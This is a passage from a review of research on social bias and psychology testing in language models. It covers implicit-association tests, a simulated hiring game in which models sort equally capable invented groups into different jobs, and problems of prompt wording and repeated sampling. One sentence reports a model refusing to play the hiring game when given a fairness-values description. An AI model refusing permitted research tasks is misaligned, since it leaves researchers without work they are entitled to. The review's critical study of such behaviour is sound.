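Oldenhof and colleagues gave the models' test to 40 people, using the Straattaal words and names. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 attempts they sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had apparently noticed the two categories and applied a rule rather than responding automatically. On a longer version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. The link between Straattaal and migration is also partly factual, since the variety emerged in communities with many migrants. A high score may therefore show only that a model knows where the words come from.

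Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test is indirect but not necessarily implicit. Their comparison with direct ratings supports this. The models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.58, whereas people's IAT scores were only weakly related to their ratings (0.19, which could be chance). The models may express the same associations in both tests.

Asking models about their pairings has given mixed results. In an example in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT did the pairing task and was then asked "could you be wrong?" Its reply indicated that it had interpreted the prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own biased responses and found that it mostly failed to detect the bias. Neither kind of answer reliably shows how the pairings came about.

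The contrast with BBQ is also less clear than it looks, because BBQ lets a model answer that it can't tell. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the same difficulty in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, where they had models fill blanks in a sentence with names from two groups and then rate a statement of the same stereotype on a scale that included "neutral". In the Llama family, larger models chose more stereotyped names but agreed less often with the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as implicit bias growing with model size, but larger models would produce the same results if they knew stereotypes better and were better at rejecting them.

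A task with correct answers more clearly separates knowing a stereotype from relying on it. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave models one word at a time with two combined labels, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The correct label is the one that contains the word's category, so "office" would go with "Career" whichever gender appears beside it. A model that knows the stereotype can therefore still label every word correctly.

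Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower when the labels went against the stereotype about careers, and 2 points lower when they went against the one about science. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on careers and almost not at all on science, and GPT-5 showed no clear effect on either. The Claude result is evidence that a stereotype can interfere with a simple task, but each condition had only 80 words, so 8.6 points is about seven extra mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid also didn't vary the wording of the prompt.

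Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the word task, which may make it less realistic, but argue that the more closely a bias test resembles a decision, the better it should predict it. They also caution against comparing their scores with human IAT scores and don't claim to measure anything unconscious. They wouldn't want a model with no stereotypical associations, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

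The human test doesn't settle what a score means for behaviour either. *Detection of Racial Bias from Physiological Responses* (2021) cites a review of 122 studies in which the IAT predicted behaviour better than people's own reports did on sensitive topics such as race. Critics, including Frederick Oswald and others, describe its effects on discrimination as "small effect sizes of unknown societal significance". Apsel and Jones favour a view in which the IAT mainly picks up what people often see and hear together, whatever they personally believe. A word test on a model trained on human writing might well pick up the same thing. (Models can also learn a stereotype during a task, from the results of their own choices.)

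Bai and colleagues respond to this dispute by treating the word test as a first sign of a possible problem, to be followed by tests of actual decisions. Work by Bui and others, cited by Oldenhof and colleagues, includes such a test. Models linked speakers of German dialects to traits such as carelessness, and these associations carried over into simulated hiring decisions.

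## Experiments in which models form stereotypes about invented groups

The stereotypes in word-pairing tests come from what people have written. A model might also form a new stereotype from its own experience, as it makes repeated decisions about members of a group and sees the results. To test this, researchers invent groups that have no reputation and make them all equally good.

### How a lucky start becomes a false belief

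Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, explain how someone with no prejudice can come to believe that equal groups differ. Imagine a newcomer to a city with four groups of people. In each of 40 rounds, the newcomer asks a member of one group for help. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the newcomer doesn't know this. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures with a group, a reasonable estimate of how often its members help is

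$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Every group therefore starts at 50%. If the first person asked belongs to the red group and helps, the estimate for red rises to 67%, and a second success raises it to 75%. The other three estimates stay at 50%.

The researchers simulated this with a standard method called Thompson sampling. For each group, a program draws a random guess from the success rates that fit the record so far, then picks the group with the highest guess. After one success with red, the chance of picking red again rises from 25% to 40%, and after ten in a row it reaches 79%. In 50 simulated games, the program mostly stayed with one group and rated it above the others. A program that chose at random rated the groups more accurately. Two online experiments with 2,404 people found the same effect.

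The newcomer ends up roughly right about the favourite group and wrong about the neglected ones. The mistake lasts because correcting it would mean passing over a reliable helper to try someone from another group.

### A different job for each group

This explains why people might prefer one group, but many stereotypes are more specific, such as "competent but cold". Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, therefore added jobs. They told participants that the mayor of the fictional Toma City wanted help hiring people from four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. The 20 jobs fell into four types, based on how people see those who do them: warm and competent (such as doctors), competent but less warm (lawyers), warm but less competent (childcare aides), and neither (janitors). Participants earned money for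 successful hires, and every hire had a 90% chance of success.

Suppose a manager hires a Tufa as a garbage collector, who succeeds. The manager then hires a Tufa as a doctor, who fails by chance, as one in ten hires does. When the manager next needs a vet, they reason that vets are like doctors and pick an Aima, who succeeds. After three hires, the manager has some reason to send Tufas to low-status jobs and Aimas to high-status ones, although the groups are identical.

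Some of the 1,310 participants made their own hiring decisions, while others watched the mayor hire at random. Those who made their own decisions sorted the groups into different jobs more than the mayor did, and they rated the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence. One participant, for example, mostly hired Aimas for jobs like doctor and Rekus for jobs like janitor, then rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither. Many others showed a weaker version of this pattern.

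### The hiring game with language models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each model played a hiring consultant in Toma City whose task was to make as many good hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and four applicants, one from each group. It chose one and learned whether it had earned a point. The chance of success was again 90% for every group and job. Each model played 30 games with a prompt that asked only for an answer and 30 with one that asked for reasoning first, except for reasoning models, which reason anyway.

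To measure how strongly a model sorted the groups, Wu and colleagues used entropy, which is higher the more evenly a group's hires are spread. If a share $p_j$ of a group's hires went to job type $j$, the group's entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\log_2 p_j$$

With four job types, $H$ is at most 2 bits. The stratification index is the average of $2-H$ over groups and games. A group scores 2 if all its hires are for one type of job, 1 if they are split evenly between two types, and 0 if they are split evenly among all four. A group with ten hires split 7, 2, 1 and 0 scores about 0.84.

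Fair random assignment doesn't score 0, because each group gets only about ten jobs and chance rarely spreads ten jobs evenly. A split of 5, 2, 2 and 1 already scores 0.24. For $n$ random hires, the average is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2n\ln 2}$$

which is 0.22 for ten hires, and higher for a group that happens to get fewer. Wu and colleagues report 0.25 for random assignment.

| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
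|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answer only | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models' average is 65% above the human score. Measured from random assignment rather than zero, it is nearly twice the human score (1.14 compared with 0.59). The "frontier" models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study, but gives no separate scores for them.

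In every model family, newer or larger models sorted the groups more. Models that did better on BBQ, the direct test of stereotypes, also tended to sort them more. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, while weaker ones choose more or less at random.

A low score doesn't always mean a model is fair. A model that hired Tufas for every job would score close to 0, because the Tufas would be spread evenly over the job types and the other groups would have no jobs to count. Claude 3 Haiku scored less than an eighth as high as Claude Sonnet 4, and no higher than random assignment would. The index alone doesn't show whether it treated the groups evenly or hired one group for nearly everything.

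### Whether the favoured group changes

With invented groups, the favourites mostly changed from game to game, as they should if they depend on early luck. If "Tufa" just sounded to a model like a name for doctors, the model would make Tufas doctors in every game. Wu and colleagues compared the jobs that the same group got in different games, using a measure that is 0 if the group always gets the same mix of job types and 1 if the mixes never overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. In a version with real groups, such as Black and Asian applicants, and jobs that people associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.14 to 0.30.

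Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception. Without written reasoning, it scored 0.30, although it confined each group almost entirely to one job type. If it had matched groups with job types at random in each game, two games would have agreed about a quarter of the time, and the score would have been about 0.75. Claude must therefore often have given the same group the same job type in different games.

A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave five models single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 choices for each model and prompt. The stratification scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, whereas random assignment of 400 hires across four groups would score about 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had no initial associations because all the scores are below 0.25, but that is the score for random assignment with 40 hires. Claude without reasoning again had the highest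 score, 0.23. A few groups that it rarely chose could have inflated this score, but it probably started with some preference. When Claude reasoned first, it scored 0.08 on this check and 0.61 on the comparison between games, so in that case its sorting does seem to have come from experience.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths had already used the names in the travel game, so Toma City may appear in some models' training data. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model resettles refugees in Canadian cities. It used the names of four very small peoples, such as the Ket and the Udi, and awarded no points. Five frontier models still averaged 1.13.

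### When repeating a choice costs nothing

The main objection to the hiring game is that sorting the groups doesn't lower the player's score. Every hire has a 90% chance of success, so a model can expect 36 points whether it sorts the groups completely or picks at random. The player doesn't know this, but a player who has found a group that nearly always succeeds can gain very little by looking for a better one. The player also reads in the prompt that jobs may require different skills, which is a reason to think the groups might suit different jobs.

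Repetition alone could produce a score close to the models' average of 1.39. Suppose a simple program picks a group at random for each of the four job types and always hires from that group for that type. Sometimes it will pick the same group for two or more types. On average, it would score about 1.3 if groups with more hires count for more, or 1.5 if all the groups it hires from count equally. People scored much lower, so they must have tried alternatives, which this program never does.

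Repetition alone doesn't explain scores like o3's 1.83, which require giving each job type to a different group. The program would do that in only 9% of games. o3 may have generalised from failures, as the manager did after hiring a Tufa doctor. Or its near-perfect sorting may have begun as exploration, if it tried a new group whenever it met a new type of job and then stayed with whatever worked.

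Wu and colleagues tested the objection by lowering the chance of success to 10% for every group and job. A player who keeps failing has good reason to try someone else, and people spread their hires more when Bai, Griffiths and Fiske made success rarer. The models also spread their hires more, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, compared with 0.31 when it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored below random assignment. The researchers left out reasoning models because of the cost.

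The high success rate therefore explains much, but not all, of the sorting. Real jobs also vary in difficulty. When the researchers set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's estimate of the share of people who could do it, from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. That is close to what people scored in the original game, and well above random assignment.

### Temperature, instructions and bonuses

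Asking for written reasoning lowered the index for most frontier models in the original game, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature to 1.5 had even less effect. Scores did not change significantly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen's fell only to 0.91. This makes sense if the models were nearly certain of their choices. A model that gives one group a probability of 99% at temperature 1, and divides the rest equally among the other three, still gives it 94% at 1.5. The researchers could test high temperatures only with direct answers, because written reasoning turned to gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

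The researchers also tried four ways of encouraging fairness or diversity. Three of these were telling the model to "try to be fair", describing it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and describing Toma City as a place that values diversity. These three helped only sometimes, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the description of its values. The instruction to be fair is also ambiguous, since it could mean hiring whoever seems best for the job.

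The fourth change was a bonus for variety. If the model had already hired $n$ people from a group for a type of job, hiring another earned an extra

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

points. The first Tufa in a type of job brings a full extra point, the second half a point, and so on. Nearly every model then spread its hires more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people with the same bonus. Gemini remained the exception.

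The bonus changes which strategy earns the most points. If ten jobs of one type all go to the same group, the bonuses add up to about 2.9 points, compared with 6.7 if the jobs are spread as evenly as possible. Over a whole game, spreading the jobs adds about 15 points, which is large compared with the 36 a player can expect from successful hires. The models' response shows that they could avoid sorting the groups when doing so earned more points, but not that they came to see the groups as equal. Wu and colleagues also caution that such a bonus can lower the number of successful hires where groups really suit different jobs.

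Information about individuals also helped. In the resettlement game, adding each refugee's age and education lowered the average index by 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which should have little to do with adapting to a city, lowered it by 0.42. Part of the improvement may come just from having something other than ethnicity to choose by.

### Unequal hiring and beliefs about a group

A model that hires only Wekis as janitors treats the Wekis unequally, whatever it believes about them. This matters in practice because a rejected applicant loses the job either way. But a hiring record is only indirect evidence of a stereotype, which is a belief or association. The program that picks a group for each job type and never changes its choice contains no information about what any group is like.

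In the experiment with people, the researchers measured hiring and also had participants rate each group's warmth and competence after the game. The ratings differed more among participants who had done their own hiring. This effect was less certain than the effect on hiring, which is a reason not to substitute one measure for the other. In the main game with models, Wu and colleagues measured only who got which job. They did not ask the models what the groups were like.

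A follow-up experiment did test the models' beliefs, this time with groups that really differed. Each group had a different best type of job, in which it succeeded 90% of the time, and it succeeded 85%, 80% and 75% of the time in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say which group was most likely to succeed at a particular job. They named the best group 26.3% of the time and the worst 23.3%, about what guessing would give. Doubling the number of rounds did not improve their answers.

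Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were misled by early results and failed to explore. However, no player could have learned much from so few hires. Even a player that tried every group equally often in each type of job would see each combination only two or three times in 40 rounds, and five times in 80. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 85% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 680 hires from each group. Telling the best group from the worst would take almost 100 from each.

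The answers show that a model will name a group on very little evidence. But the question asked which group was most likely to succeed, implying that one was. The results also don't show whether the models named the groups they had been hiring, as they would if a belief had guided their choices. A more direct test would copy the human comparison. It would show some models a record of random hires, let others do their own hiring, and ask both sets to rate the groups, with "no difference" as a possible answer.

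### Reputations in a simulated workplace

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, asked models for their opinions of individual colleagues. The agents in each experiment all ran on the same model and had numbers instead of names. In each episode, a program gave every agent a random job, such as data scientist or janitor, and every job had an 80% chance of success. The system announced the results, and the agents then talked in pairs, in small groups or to everyone. In some experiments, an AI boss later assigned the jobs instead, using the full record of results and conversations. At the end of each phase, the agents evaluated one another, and another model turned the evaluations into lists of who suited which job.

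Within a single run, agents strongly associated particular colleagues with particular jobs. Averaged over all runs, the associations nearly disappeared, so the numbers themselves carried no bias. Guo and Xu measured the strength of the associations with

$$RSI=\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\times\ln N$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the score of the strongest job category, $C_{\text{total}}$ is the sum over all categories and $N$ is the number of categories. With four categories, an even spread scores 0.35 and complete concentration scores 1.39. The average was about 0.7 with random tasks and 0.9 with an AI boss, which would put roughly 50% and 65% of the total in the strongest category.

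Guo and Xu call these associations stereotypes, but the agents did not belong to groups. If agents conclude that agent 3 is a good data scientist because it has succeeded at that task twice, they have formed an opinion about agent 3 from its record, not a belief about a kind of person. The opinion may be mistaken, since every agent was equally good at every task.

Chance could also produce much of the concentration, at least in short runs. An agent that gets four tasks at random from four equally likely categories will get at least two from the same category 91% of the time. In those cases, it would score 0.69 or more if its colleagues just listed what it had done. This effect shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the scores need to be compared with what random task records of the same length would produce.

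The higher scores under an AI boss have a similar explanation. A boss that gives agents the tasks they have already done makes their records more specialised, and colleagues who read those records will describe them as specialists. The boss may well have repeated early assignments that were accidental, much as the models did in Toma City. But the evaluations can't show that the agents became more prejudiced, since the records they were describing were also more lopsided.

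## Prompt wording, repeated samples and the comparison with people

A model can answer the same question hundreds of times in a few minutes, so experiments on models often have thousands of data points. But answers from one model, often to one prompt, provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

### Why 200 answers are not 200 participants

Suppose a researcher writes a false-belief question in ten wordings that mean the same thing and collects 20 answers to each from one model. The model is always right with five of the wordings and right 40% of the time with the other five, so its average is 70%. If the researcher treats the answers as 200 independent observations, the standard error of that average is

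$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx0.032$$

or about 3 percentage points. But answers to the same wording tend to be alike, and there are only ten wordings. Their ten percentages have a standard deviation of about 32 points, so with wordings as the unit the standard error is

$$\frac{0.316}{\sqrt{10}}\approx0.10$$

or 10 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 47% to 93%, instead of from 64% to 76%. The 200 answers are worth about as much as 21 independent ones.

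Collecting 200 answers to each wording would reduce the first figure to 1 point but leave the second at about 10. Using forty wordings with five answers each would reduce the second figure to about 5.

The larger error matters for predicting how the model would do with a new wording, so someone who will only ever use these ten wordings can ignore it. Neither error accounts for variation across stories or models, because the researcher tested only one story and one model.

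*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) uses the statistical term "pseudoreplication" for treating a model's repeated answers as separate participants. It is like having one person read 40 sentences and reporting 40 participants. Starting a new conversation for each answer doesn't solve this. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), such answers may be independent draws from one model but are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Lin recommends averaging the answers within each cluster or using a statistical model that accounts for the clusters. Lin also advises researchers who test fewer than five models to describe those models and not generalise to others.

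Repeated runs can also make an effect look enormous. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, predicting the employer's move first raised GPT-4.1's earnings by half. That was an increase of 6.3 standard deviations, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The standard deviation was tiny because results vary much less across about 50 runs of one model with one prompt than across 50 people.

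### Which changes to a prompt matter

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (*The Unsampled Truth*, 2026) had 13 small open models answer a personality questionnaire as one of five described people. They used five equivalent versions each of the description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), which gives $5^4=625$ prompts for each question and person. To compare two prompts, they measured how far, on average, the answers to one would have to move along the five-point scale to match the answers to the other. If one prompt always produces a 3 and another produces 3 and 4 equally often, the distance is 0.5.

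Answers to equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols had more effect than rephrasing the question or the description. For many questions, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation than the person the model was playing. However, this compares four sources of variation with one, and the descriptions may have contained little information about personality. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

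The scoring method can exaggerate how much prompt wording affects a model's results. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models general tests of knowledge and reasoning with 12 versions of the instructions. On one science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method, but half a point when another model judged Gemma-2's written answers. Schwager and colleagues also used probabilities, so they might have found smaller differences with another method.

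That half point is an average over many questions, and the results on individual questions varied more. When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 versions. Such changes tend to cancel out in a test with hundreds of questions, but not in an experiment that uses a single story.

The order of the options can matter too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) includes a survey question about the importance of religion in which 1 means "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. A model with a steady opinion should switch numbers between versions, while one that favours the number 1 would not. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) describes a similar reversal on a depression questionnaire. With the options reversed, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored as significantly less depressed, and Qwen as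 slightly more depressed. A tendency to choose later options or higher numbers could explain the lower scores, but the experiment can't separate the two because the order and the numbering changed together.

Asking for a written reason is a bigger change than rewording the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared three ways of answering questions about affordable housing: a choice alone, a choice followed by a reason, and a reason followed by a choice. Across 90 matched sets of prompts, the format changed the choices of all three small models to some extent. Gemma 3 12B's choices were especially affected when it gave its reason first, while Qwen 2.5 14B's were more consistent.

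Newer and larger models may be steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, though, a model that changes its verdict 20% of the time would still get this result in 38% of tests. Switching on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts on 100 dilemmas, but the amount of reasoning differed greatly between models (Claude averaged 33 tokens and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639).

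The experiments with games and stories in several languages found that translation affects results too. Lin also cites work by Sadhu and others in which models that passed false-belief tests failed translated ones.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the type of rewording. On the mathematics problems in *FormInv* (2026), GPT-4o tied for first among nine models and Claude Sonnet came seventh when the researchers changed the order of a comparison. When they replaced a term with its definition, Claude Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. Some sets had only about 25 problems, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, testing a single kind of paraphrase is not enough to show that one model is more robust than another.

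### When a new wording changes the task

A different answer to a reworded question is noise only if the task is still the same. Renaming the options shouldn't affect the answer. Making the container transparent in a false-belief test should, because the character can then see what is inside. Translating the prompt falls somewhere in between, as does asking for a reason first, which gives the model an extra step to work out its answer. Researchers should report results for these versions separately, because an average may not describe how the model does on any one of them.

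Researchers comparing conditions can write several wordings of each one and check whether results vary more between conditions than between wordings. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this to test whether five models abandon correct answers under pressure. The standard deviation between conditions was 2.1 times that between wordings of the same condition. This is good evidence that the kind of pressure mattered, but the wording mattered too. If both effects follow a bell curve, a study with one wording per condition would put two conditions in the wrong order about 14% of the time, and a study with four wordings per condition would do so about half as often.

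A model can also react too little to a change in wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios with small edits. For example, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The table includes Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

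| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, edited scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o mini would look the most robust on a test that only counted changed answers. The model might have read "shave" as a typo, although it was told that surprising words were not mistakes. All four models are now old, but the design is still useful because a good test includes edits that should change the answer as well as edits that shouldn't.

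### One correct answer and sixteen

Even a high average score can hide inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test is general rather than social. Its questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

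The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, would all be correct. If a model answered question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single mistake in the 24 answers to a family lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

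If the models' mistakes had been spread at random over all the tries, the average would have been only about 60%, so the models must have made many of their mistakes on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what was different, much as older models did with altered false-belief stories.

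These results don't show that the models are less consistent than people, because each person tried a question only once and saw none of the variants. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't show how well people or models do on easy questions in general.

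A theory-of-mind test could use the same scoring. Kosinski's rule that a model must solve all eight versions of a story already measures consistency across versions, but not across repeated tries.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

Many reports give little detail about their human participants. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that process images. Only 49 gave any human results, and one of those stated a time limit. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. The standard is for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but reports of psychology experiments need the same details.

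Studies that compare models with people also need to report how they paid participants and checked their attention. People who earn more for correct answers may try harder, and people who answer online surveys for a flat fee may click through without reading. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is a good example of a matched comparison. The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded two who didn't finish and three who failed a preplanned attention check. They gave the remaining 115 people and four language models the same short stories about rules, such as a ban on vehicles in a park. Some people and some runs of each model got published stories, while others got newly written ones, which helps to detect memorisation.

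Researchers should exclude participants for inattention, not for the behaviour under study. Hua, Wang and Artzi broke this rule when they removed people whose descriptions kept changing.

Memory and time are harder to match. Kelly and colleagues let people use pen and paper but no calculator or web search, because the models had no tools either. Sohail and colleagues gave people three or four seconds per move and no written record. Timing a model doesn't help much. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini's response times did not reliably indicate how it reasoned, whereas people's can. Researchers can instead limit how much a model writes before it answers, and give people the same record of earlier rounds that the model sees.

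Identical materials may measure different things in people and models. Lin argues that researchers must rule this out before they compare average scores. GPT-4 scored low on Strachan and colleagues' faux pas test, for example, mostly because it avoided committing to an answer.

### Comparing errors and spread

Two groups can have the same average and still make different mistakes. Suppose people and a model each get 80% of a set of two-choice questions right, taking the majority answer as the people's answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer on

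$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$$

of the questions. Agreement well above 68% would mean that they tend to find the same questions hard. In Kelly and colleagues' results, people and models did not. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. A few items can also dominate a model's errors. In the linguistics study, GPT-4o mini was slightly better than people at spotting newly coined words, but half of its errors were on the single word "velours".

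The spread of answers matters because people disagree with one another. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared group chats simulated by eight models with chats between people. The models' messages were more alike and more positive than the people's. Some of the similarity may come from the topics, since the simulated chats included debates, which produced the most repetitive messages.

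Researchers also have to compare the same kind of variation in people and models. Schröder and colleagues report that ratings of the man who shames the elder had a standard deviation of 1.8 for people and 0.04 for GPT-4o mini. The human figure measures differences between people, while the model's figure measures differences across ten repetitions by one model. If one person rated the scenario ten times, their ratings would probably vary very little too.

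### Whose behaviour counts as human

A "human" score describes only the people who took part. Sohail and colleagues' participants were 18 to 36 years old, and Schröder and colleagues' all lived in the United States. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites a 2010 paper by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who argued that most findings about human behaviour come from a small part of the world's population. They called these people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Text from the internet over-represents the same people, so a model may resemble the usual participants more than it resembles people in general.

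One alternative is to build a separate standard for each population, as *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) does for nine countries, including Indonesia, Mexico and India. It bases each standard on what people in that country said was most important in their culture. Aharon and colleagues' culture prompt for Amsterdam and Nottingham suggests that even two nearby cities can need separate standards.

### When people are the wrong standard

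Matching the human average is not enough to show that a model reasons like people. The four models in Schröder and colleagues' study matched people almost perfectly at first, but less closely once the scenarios changed. A model could also reason like people and still score higher than they do, because people lose track of details and misread questions, and the model could make fewer of these mistakes. Adults also get some altered false-belief stories wrong, so a model with a perfect score on those would be less like them.

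Whether a model should match people depends on the test. In the Toma City hiring game, an unbiased employer is a better standard, because a model that matched people's score would still treat equally good groups unequally. But in a coordination game with a human partner, the model has to predict what people will choose, even if their choice is arbitrary.
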